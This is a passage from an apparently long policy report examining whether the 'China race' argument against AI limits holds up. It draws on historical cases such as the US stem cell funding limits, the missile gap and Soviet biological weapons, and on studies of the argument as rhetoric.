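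South Korea was on the list largely because of Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University. In 2004 he reported in *Science* that he had cloned a human embryo and derived stem cells from it. In May 2005 he reported eleven more lines, each matched to a patient whose immune system, doctors hoped, would not reject the cells. The second paper came out just before the House voted to fund research on newer lines. Moon and Cho write in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (2014) that the announcement caused a stir among American scientists over how restrictive their country's policy was.

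Hwang had fabricated his results. Investigators at his university found that he had no stem cells from cloned embryos, and *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon was the first to derive such cells, in 2013. The most dramatic evidence that a rival had overtaken America was therefore false, though the Americans who cited it could not have known that at the time.

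But Britain's and Singapore's programmes were real, and the warnings continued without Hwang. A congressional delegation to Britain announced in June 2006 that the United States was lagging (Lab Online's *Congressional delegation finds US lagging on stem cell research* (2006)). In July the Senate passed the House's funding bill, and Bush vetoed it. In 2007 Elias Zerhouni, whom Bush had appointed to run the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told senators that the country would be better served if federally funded scientists could use more stem cell lines, according to the Congressional Record (2007). The race argument and many appeals on behalf of patients had helped to persuade Congress, but they had not persuaded the president.

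### The first count and its critics

The warnings seemed to gain scientific support in April 2006, when Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) published *An international gap in human ES cell research*. They searched a database of journals from November 1998 to the end of 2004 and found 1,392 possibly relevant papers. Scientists had used or derived human embryonic stem cells in only 132 of them. From 2002 onwards there was a statistically significant gap between American and foreign papers, and they concluded that the United States was "falling behind in the international race".

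Some of their other results were more encouraging. American papers appeared in journals with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other scientists cite a journal) of 15.8, against 8.7 for foreign papers. Of the 74 institutions that published their first paper in the field in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, so the policy had not stopped new laboratories from starting.

The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006) criticized the paper and its coverage. A press release had announced that the fear of losing ground "now appears to have become a fact", and the *Washington Post* said Americans were falling behind because of the funding limits. The New Atlantis replied that American papers had risen from 3 in 2002 to 20 in 2004, and that the gap appeared only when Owen-Smith and McCormick compared America with the rest of the world combined. No other country published nearly as many. It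 added that over 85% of all the papers relied on lines that Bush had approved, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that those lines were useless.

The magazine itself mistakenly wrote that Americans had published 46% of the papers. That figure is the American share of the institutions involved, 45 out of 97. By the magazine's own figures, Americans published about a third of the papers in 2002 and a quarter in 2004. The New Atlantis repeated the error in a 2012 report that compared the stem cell gap to the illusory "missile gap" of the Cold War.

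America did still lead, which matters most for the cost premise. But rising American output doesn't prove that the limit did no harm, because output was rising everywhere. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of American papers increased nearly sevenfold, while the number from other countries increased about eightfold, from 7 to 57. Only ten papers were published worldwide in 2002, so the difference could easily be chance. Owen-Smith and McCormick also had no unrestricted field to compare with stem cells, so they couldn't separate the effect of Bush's policy from the general growth of science abroad.

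### Comparisons with an unrestricted field

Later researchers solved that problem with RNA interference (RNAi), a method of switching off individual genes. American scientists published the breakthrough in 1998, the same year as Thomson's, and it caused similar excitement but no moral controversy.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries*, compared 1,112 papers that cited Thomson's stem cell discovery with 1,951 that cited the original RNAi paper, up to 2006, and 19,096 that cited 50 other important biology papers from 1998. Americans wrote 47% of the RNAi papers and 46% of the general group, but only 36% of the stem cell papers. If their share had matched their share of biology generally, they would have published over a quarter more stem cell papers. Levine suggested that some of the missing work might have moved to private companies, which have less reason to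 publish.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) give the most careful estimate of how the effect changed over time in *Growing Stem Cells*. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each of 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi every year until 2007. A citation usually means that someone is building on the earlier work.

They then compared how the ratio of American to foreign follow-on papers changed in the two fields, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans at first published one follow-on paper for every foreign one in both fields, and later published 0.9 in RNAi and 0.45 in stem cells. The drop to 0.9 reflects the growth of foreign science, which would have happened anyway. The stem cell ratio should also have dropped to 0.9, so 0.45 is half of what one would expect.

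By this measure, American follow-on research was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a clear gap. They found a similar fall and recovery when they used papers printed next to the founding ones in the same journals, instead of RNAi, as the comparison.

Bush's policy can hardly have caused most of the drop in 2001, because he announced it in August and an experiment usually takes at least six months to reach print. The 2010 draft of *Growing Stem Cells* said that the data did not support the view that enacting the policy had itself caused the decline. By 2012 the three economists were treating the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the NIH had stopped reviewing applications, as part of the shock. That is plausible, because a scientist choosing a project cares whether a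 grant will exist in two years. Levine likewise found that countries with long, unresolved debates tended to underperform, even if they ended up with permissive rules.

Moon and Cho reached a more favourable result. They found 993 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1998 to 2008 and sorted them by subject, because Bush had stopped federal funding for deriving new lines but not for learning what existing ones could do. The table gives the American share in each period.

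| Field | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human embryonic stem cell research | 22% | 30% | 31% |
| Deriving new lines | 25% | 14% | 27% |
| Turning stem cells into other cell types | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| RNAi, for comparison | 47% | 39% | 34% |

America's overall share of stem cell papers rose while its share of RNAi papers fell. Within stem cell research, its share dropped only for papers on deriving new lines, and it had recovered by 2008. These shares look low because a paper by teams in three countries is counted three times. Moon and Cho list 423 papers with at least one American author, or 43% of the total.

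The figures for deriving stem cell lines rest on very few papers. Americans contributed to two in the first period and five in the second. Israel, China and Britain passed America in the second period, but their percentages amount to only about seven papers for Israel and six each for China and Britain, so one good year at a single American laboratory could have reversed the order.

### Who lost and who recovered

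These studies disagree about whether America did worse overall, partly because they count different papers. Levine's study and the one by Furman and colleagues tracked papers that cite early discoveries, which include work in neighbouring fields, while Moon and Cho searched for papers about the cells themselves. Moon and Cho's rising American share also starts from only 14 papers in 1998 to 2001, so the percentages make the rise look like stronger evidence than it is.

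Their findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. America published more than any other country throughout. Its weakest years came soon after 2001, and it had largely recovered by 2007 or 2008. The policy and the uncertainty around it probably prevented a good deal of American research for about three years, and less after that, but did not end the country's lead.

Scientists outside the richest universities bore most of the loss. Furman and colleagues estimate that output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading American research universities and by 46% elsewhere. The leading universities had almost fully recovered by 2004, and the others never quite did. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and by 2006 had raised about $50 million from the kind of donors that small state universities lacked.

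Working with foreign scientists was another way around the limit. The Center for American Progress's *Minding the Stem Cell Gap* had argued that the policy made international collaboration harder. Yet Moon and Cho found that 41% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, compared with 23% of those on RNAi. The share was 70% for papers on deriving new lines. The foreign partners in that work tended to come from countries with looser rules, so some of the research that Americans couldn't fund with federal grants went ahead in laboratories abroad, with American co-authors.

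State money came too late to explain the start of the recovery. California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004, but lawsuits delayed it. The first state to award research grants was New Jersey, in December 2005, and by then American output had been recovering for more than a year. Private money came sooner, and Furman and colleagues think it roughly matched federal spending. States eventually paid for a lot of research, but Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* warned that such funding was precarious and noted that New Jersey was reconsidering a planned $450 million.

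Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia gained most clearly. Levine found that Singapore's share of stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of biology papers, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Chinese scientists also published more than expected, but the same was true in RNA interference, so China's growing investment in science probably explains more of its gain than Bush's policy does. The shares of new stem cell lines derived in China, South Korea and Britain all fell back after 2005.

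None of these countries turned its gains into a lasting lead in medicine. The first three clinical trials of treatments made from human embryonic stem cells were in the United States, and one of them used a line that Bush had approved. Hurlbut and Robert (2012) wrote that the cells had still produced no treatment that had passed FDA review. In 2007 Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto and Thomson in Wisconsin showed that they could reprogram ordinary human cells to behave much like embryonic ones. This made the disputed technology less important, and half the discovery came from Japan, which Levine had classed as underperforming.

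President Obama lifted Bush's restriction in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new lines that December. Congress's ban on funding the destruction of embryos remained, so federal money could pay for studying new lines but still not for deriving them. *The race is on* found that American publication nonetheless slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the last year of that period. By then many scientists could work on reprogrammed cells instead. In the first half of 2011, 45% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells had an American author, according to a *New Scientist* count that The New Atlantis cites.

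### How far the case carries over

In this case the persistence premise was true, since most rivals continued their research. The cost premise was half true, because the limit slowed American scientists but didn't change who led the field overall. The durability premise was mostly false, because the countries that gained an advantage in deriving stem cell lines lost much of it within a few years.

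Not every limit would be this harmless. American scientists recovered largely because Bush had restricted only one source of money. A ban on the research would also have stopped the work that Harvard's donors paid for. Frontier AI companies already depend on private money, so a law that stopped them from training large models would leave them no alternative, except perhaps moving abroad.

If follow-on papers are a fair measure of progress, the yearly shortfalls that Furman and colleagues estimated add up to nearly three years of expected work lost over seven years. Embryonic stem cell research could tolerate that delay because treatments were decades away and Americans could read what foreigners published. A similar delay in AI would be several times longer than a lead of three to ten months. The stem cell case is therefore much better evidence about limits on embryo research than about an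 AI pause. However, if uncertainty caused the fall in 2001, a government that argues for years about an AI rule may slow its researchers before it imposes any limits.

America also had many rivals in stem cells, most of them friendly. When Britain or Israel made progress, American scientists gained collaborators, and no single country could collect all the benefits. A contest with only China would offer fewer partners and might do more damage to the loser, and the stem cell record can't be used to test the stakes premise for a contest of that kind.

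A count of papers also can't measure the good that Bush meant to protect. His stated aim was that taxpayers should not encourage further destruction of embryos, and a government can achieve that whatever Singapore does. If he had wanted to stop people anywhere from destroying embryos, his policy would have largely failed, because by the end of 2004 scientists had published work with 44 lines that the NIH had not approved. The New Atlantis argued in 2006 that the limit should stand even if it had "crippled" American stem cell science.

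## Earlier races: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and biological weapons

In stem cell research, America competed mostly with friendly countries, but the China-race argument draws on fear of an enemy. Historians can now compare several earlier fears of this kind with what the enemy was doing. During the Second World War, Americans raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which had largely given up on it. Around 1960, the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles, but far fewer than Americans believed. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had abandoned its own.

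### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, stayed in Germany under the Nazis. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead in developing a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces the first American and British bomb efforts to this fear, which was strongest among scientists who had fled Europe, such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein.

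Germany dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb early. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists on the German project expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Hitler decided against a crash programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The American crash programme, the Manhattan Project, began that summer, so Germany was out of the race for nearly all of the project's duration.

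British intelligence concluded in January 1944 that German atomic work was confined to small-scale research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof, so a scientific intelligence team called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for it. In Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, called the evidence "irrefutable" in a recollection quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

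Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. They conceded it was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going.

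Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. He had asked others who shared his doubts why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

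The United States did not change its policy when it discovered that there was no race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. By then the project had its own momentum and a new target, Japan, and the United States dropped two bombs there three months after Germany surrendered.

The scientists' decision to push for a bomb in 1942 was still reasonable given how little they knew, as Belfield and Ruhl accept. Even a one-in-ten chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb would have justified a great deal of effort. But Belfield and Ruhl point out that the project took 0.4% of American economic output in 1944, brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The American lead in the most powerful weapon yet built had lasted four years, and the United States had not used it to stop the Soviet Union from catching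 up. That is evidence against the durability premise, although espionage shortened the lead.

### The missile gap

The mistake about Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier one about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés watched 28 long-range Bison bombers fly over Moscow. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many, and official estimates soon forecast 500 within a few years. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later studied the bombers' tail numbers in photographs. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, which meant that the factory was making planes in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

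Before the two sides settled the matter, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched the satellite Sputnik. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the analysts then dropped the bomber forecast, but Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. Bird and Bird reprint his account in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified CIA documents and commentary.

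By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. If the Soviets were about to deploy hundreds, he reasoned, the CIA must have missed most of the tests. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, and together they took the theory to the CIA's director. The agency searched for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was right that so few tests were inconsistent with the forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the error was in the forecast.

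The table compares the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one. Premier Nikita Khrushchev hid this by boasting of mass production.

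American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. The next spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said the supposedly large Soviet missile force was a bluff. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut the intelligence agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, as saying that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four. Four was the true number, but analysts settled on it later. Ellsberg remembered the United States having about 40, so it was ahead whether the Soviets had four or 25.

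The Soviet threat was real, though. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. The Soviets were arming fast, and the persistence premise was true in that sense, but the belief that they were ahead of the United States was wrong.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the country was "losing the satellite missile race", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, says in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that he discovered within three weeks of taking office that the gap was in America's favour. His account is too simple, because the official estimate in June 1961 still allowed for 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates definitive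 proof to late that year. But McNamara did tell reporters early on that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. He recalled that the Republican leader in the Senate responded by calling for the election to be rerun.

The administration built a large missile force anyway. The head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The Air Force cut that to 3,000, and McNamara recommended 1,000. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, says in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he thought 500 or 600 would be enough, and that Kennedy's campaign claims and pressure from the Air Force both contributed to the higher number. In November 1961, two months after the new estimate, the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* still asked the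 president to choose between military leaders who thought the programme too small and staff who thought it too big. By 1967 the country had its 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missile launchers on submarines.

McNamara later accepted that this was more than the United States had needed to deter an attack. He also thought the surplus had provoked the huge Soviet build-up that followed. The Soviets had other reasons for it, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, but if he was even partly right, the false belief in a missile gap helped to start an arms race.

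Many people gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force could ask for more missiles, and Convair could hope to sell them. Democrats could use the issue against President Eisenhower. He had good reason to doubt the gap but, as the National Park Service notes, could not refute it publicly without revealing American spying. Khrushchev also gained, because the belief made him look stronger than he was.

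Yet the most accurate forecasts also came from services with an interest in the answer, the Army and Navy. They competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would weaken the Air Force's claim. They forecast that the Soviets would have about 50 missiles in mid-1961, which was too high but much closer than the other forecasts. Other analysts dismissed their figures, partly because the motive was obvious.

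### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers believed that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. They also worried that biological weapons were cheap enough for many poorer countries to copy. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

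In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It has no system of inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme. They created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked alongside the army on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. This is the strongest historical support for the persistence premise, because the Soviet Union continued after the United States stopped alone, and then broke an agreement it had helped write.

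Outsiders took almost twenty years to be sure that the Soviet programme existed. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 it showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

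Soviet officials had a race argument of their own. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. They were wrong, but American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has written that the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme. Nobody knows how much this influenced the Soviet leadership. Soviet biologists also had something to gain, because the promise of new weapons brought in money for genetics, which Stalin had suppressed.

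American restraint seems to have done the United States very little harm. The Soviet Union is not known to have used its new weapons against any country, and it couldn't openly threaten anyone with them without admitting that it had broken the treaty. Americans were still in danger, because Soviet scientists were developing germs that resisted antibiotics and, by Alibek's account, planned to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles. American stocks of anthrax would not have cured anyone infected in an attack, but vaccines, medicines and better intelligence would have helped, and the treaty allows all of them. When Washington learned of the Soviet programme, it pressed Moscow to end it and did not restart its own. That pressure only partly succeeded, and American officials still say that Russia has an offensive programme.

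With biological weapons, the persistence premise was true, but the limit was still a good idea because the cost and stakes premises were false. The United States still had nuclear weapons, and stored anthrax did nothing for the Soviet economy. It would be risky to expect the same with AI, because a country that secretly built a much better AI could use it every day for research, hacking and weapons design.

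### Recurring errors

These two false alarms and one undetected betrayal show how intelligent people came to be wrong, but not how often warnings about a rival are right. The cases are famous because the errors were so large, and people tend to forget a warning that turned out to be correct. When President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, for example, partly for fear that the Soviets would build one, the Soviets were already working on one. To estimate how often such warnings are right, historians would have to list them before anyone knew the outcome and then check each one.

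During the missile gap scare, American analysts confused what the Soviets could build with what they meant to build. The CIA tried to correct this in its February 1960 estimate by forecasting the likely Soviet programme instead of the largest possible one. Senators accused the agency of changing its method to make the gap disappear. The new forecast was still far too high, but the method was better. Geoffrey Miller later made the same mistake about BGI when he mistook the Chinese company's ability to sequence DNA for a national plan to breed geniuses.

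Planning around a rival's capability is defensible because intentions can change in a week, while missiles take years to build. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara insisted that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case". That makes sense when the main cost of overreacting is money. When the reaction is itself dangerous, as skipping safety tests on a powerful AI would be, planners also have to consider the worst case that the reaction could cause.

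Sources with a stake in the outcome do the most damage when nobody else's figures are available. After 1958, analysts at RAND, who advised the Air Force, no longer received the full national estimates and had to rely on the Air Force's numbers. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles, not knowing that other agencies were predicting 50. Most of what the public knows about the best private AI models likewise comes from the companies that built them.

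When photographs failed to show Soviet missiles, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. They could then treat any photograph without missiles as evidence of good concealment. A few photographs of empty countryside couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere, so the CIA's analysts worked out where missiles could be, mostly near railway lines, and photographed those places until few were left. Belfield and Ruhl warn that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily and lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist.

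Officials can also underestimate their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one that year. Kaplan describes a head of naval intelligence who refused for years to believe that the test had happened, because he had worked on the American project and doubted that anyone else was clever enough. Americans who assume that China can only copy risk making the same mistake.

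The biological weapons treaty shows the danger of relying on a promise that nobody can check, but the Soviet Union kept some of its promises. Under a 1987 treaty, it destroyed more than 1,800 medium-range missiles while American inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States says that within a few years Russia began developing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denies this.

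## Studies of the argument as rhetoric

Several critics have studied the China-race argument as rhetoric, asking who uses it, to what audience and what they hope to gain. They have looked in AI for the same pattern as in the missile gap scare, when the Air Force and Convair both promoted the highest estimates of Soviet strength and both stood to gain from them.

### Collecting the examples

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that wants stricter control of large technology companies, assembled an early collection of examples of the argument from lobbying papers, speeches and official reports. Its researchers concluded that companies and security officials had turned a "sporadic talking point" into an established position, which they used to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to argue for public money for AI.

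The most detailed examples concern antitrust. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that people were also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and that those companies would not be broken up. In September 2021, while Congress was considering several antitrust bills, a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that the bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter with much the same message. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to.

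The US Chamber of Commerce used the argument against a federal privacy bill in 2022. People in the privacy debate often assumed that Chinese companies could do what they liked with people's data. AI Now's researchers replied that China had been passing data protection laws while the United States still had no general federal one, though they did not claim that China enforced its laws well.

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, called the China story "a really convenient narrative" because it makes stopping to consider ethics look like losing. The collection supports her claim as it applies to the companies. But the researchers were looking for examples, so the collection doesn't show how often people with nothing at stake said the same thing.

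Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge University, warned with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he later compared what China was doing with the claim that it is racing America to superintelligence and hopes to turn it into lasting dominance. He concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

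In 2026 he and three co-authors wrote another paper, on the people who promote the story, and one of the four summarised it in Transformer. They traced the promoters' jobs, investments and government contracts as well as what they said. Alexandr Wang, for example, ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became one of Trump's senior technology officials.

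Their evidence about China includes the AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI, and the current Five-Year Plan, which mentions it only as something to explore. They also found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state crash programme would need. That is better evidence than the wording of a plan, because a government can leave its real aims out of a document but can't easily run such a programme without the chips.

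But the word "fiction" applies only to a state-led sprint to superintelligence. The persistence premise requires much less, since China could overtake a country that had stopped simply by carrying on as it is. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts part of the durability premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. And many of the examples in the 2026 paper, such as Wang's advertisement, are mainly about winning contracts or government support, and someone can exaggerate the race for those purposes without opposing any safety rules.

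### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Her study is easier to check because it uses a fixed set of texts. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on the ideas about AI that the speakers seemed to share.

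Industry witnesses kept raising three ideas, and senators repeated them. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits, and the second was that its development is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's interests and values.

Talk of inevitability resembles the futility version of the China-race argument, though it often left China out. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, doubted that a pause would ever happen, because developers were in a gold rush. The jeopardy version appears under AI nationalism, where Dally asked senators to balance worries about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Senator Chris Coons came closer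 to the leadership version. He worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies.

Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked videos, agreed that something had to be done about deepfakes but warned senators not to copy China's rules, because he thought its state-driven approach harmed the public. In the China-race argument, China is a threat because it won't restrain its companies, whereas Gupta considered it a bad example because it restrains them too much. Both arguments favor lighter American rules, but they rest on nearly opposite pictures of China. Gupta made only one of them, but a senator who accepted both would have to reconcile them.

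Leach gives examples but no counts, so her study can't show how many of the 21 witnesses brought up China. Her theme also covers more than the China-race argument, including Sam Altman's request that new laws spare small companies and Blumenthal's remark that AI is a form of expression. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list places only eight of the 21 solely in that category. Two of the others, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause.

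### Why the same argument turns up in different fields

The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for ordinary people and of the welfare state relied on the same three theses, though they had little else in common. The perversity thesis is that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that society already has. In the 1860s, for example, the British politician Robert Lowe argued that giving working men the vote would put the country's liberties at risk.

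The futility and jeopardy versions of the China-race argument take their names from Hirschman. In the jeopardy version, limits would put America's lead at risk. Amodei's warning that Chinese developers would take the risks that Americans had slowed down to avoid is a perversity argument, because a limit meant to reduce danger would increase it.

Speakers can easily apply these theses to different reforms because they need to know very little about the reform itself. They only have to name a limit, a rival and something the audience is afraid to lose. Zuckerberg could prepare the same reply for privacy rules and for a break-up of Facebook, and Cohen and Adashi could use a similar one for embryos. Speakers can also sound sympathetic, because they can regret that the country would lose too much by protecting privacy or safety without opposing either. Legislators can't check the predicted loss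 before they vote, because it lies in the future.

Hirschman noticed that the futility thesis is hard to reconcile with the others, since a reform that changes nothing can't put anything at risk. The China-race argument mostly avoids this problem, because its supporters can hold without contradiction that a limit won't affect whether a technology exists but will affect who controls it.

Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes fail in each of these ways, and he did not think that repetition made an argument false. He also found that reformers had stock arguments of their own, including the claim that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, which is how many people argue for an AI pause. Recognising one of his theses in a speech is a good reason to ask for evidence, which may or may not support the speaker.

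### Signs that the conclusion came first

Critics object that the China-race argument can be made against any limit, that its proponents don't say how large the lead or the delay would be, that they keep making it when the facts change, and that it can be used to support opposite policies. These objections are easier to judge against particular cases.

Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese and American technology, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI brought China into every proposal in its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, which supports her claim. The company warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted by Abiri. But some people who could use the argument, such as the founders of embryo-editing companies, don't. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular speaker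 ever accepts a limit. Amodei does, while Andreessen's 2023 essay leaves almost no room for one.

The campaign against California's SB 1047 did not estimate the size of the American lead over China or the delay the bill would cause. More careful proponents of the argument are more specific. Amodei limited any slowdown to the length of the lead. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, supports its case for export controls with estimates of 2026 chip production, measured in equivalents of one advanced Nvidia chip: about 6.9 million for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei.

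The American figure is 43 to 111 times as large. This gap is a reason to protect the advantage in chips, as Hudson wants. It also makes it harder to believe that the United States would lose the race because of a few days of safety testing.

The atomic bomb project is the best example of a policy that outlasted its reason, because the United States continued it after learning that Germany had no bomb. The evidence that this has happened with AI is weaker. In 2021 the Chinese government began punishing its technology giants, including Alibaba, for abusing their power. AI Now considers this awkward for American companies that had used China as an argument against antitrust laws, but the trade association still published its paper that September. Sandberg could fairly reply that China fined its companies without breaking them up.

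A more serious problem is that people have drawn the same conclusion from a narrow lead and from a comfortable one. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's safety order by citing a close race. In September 2026 Trump said that America was leading China and everyone else, but he still wanted no slowdown. If a policy is right whatever the size of the lead, the size of the lead can't be the reason for it. Amodei, by contrast, wanted faster American development in early 2025 but asked for a slowdown once AI was helping to build its successors.

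Nvidia and Anthropic both cite China when arguing about chip sales, but they reach opposite conclusions. The same thing happened with antitrust. While companies were arguing that break-ups would help China, President Biden argued in his 2021 order on competition that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Eric Schmidt's commission on AI had also warned that a few companies' hold on the industry threatened American competitiveness.

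This is the least damaging of the four complaints, because people who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it, and one side may be right. But it does mean that mentioning China can't settle a question about chip sales or mergers without showing how the sale or merger would affect the lead.

### Whether talk of a race starts one

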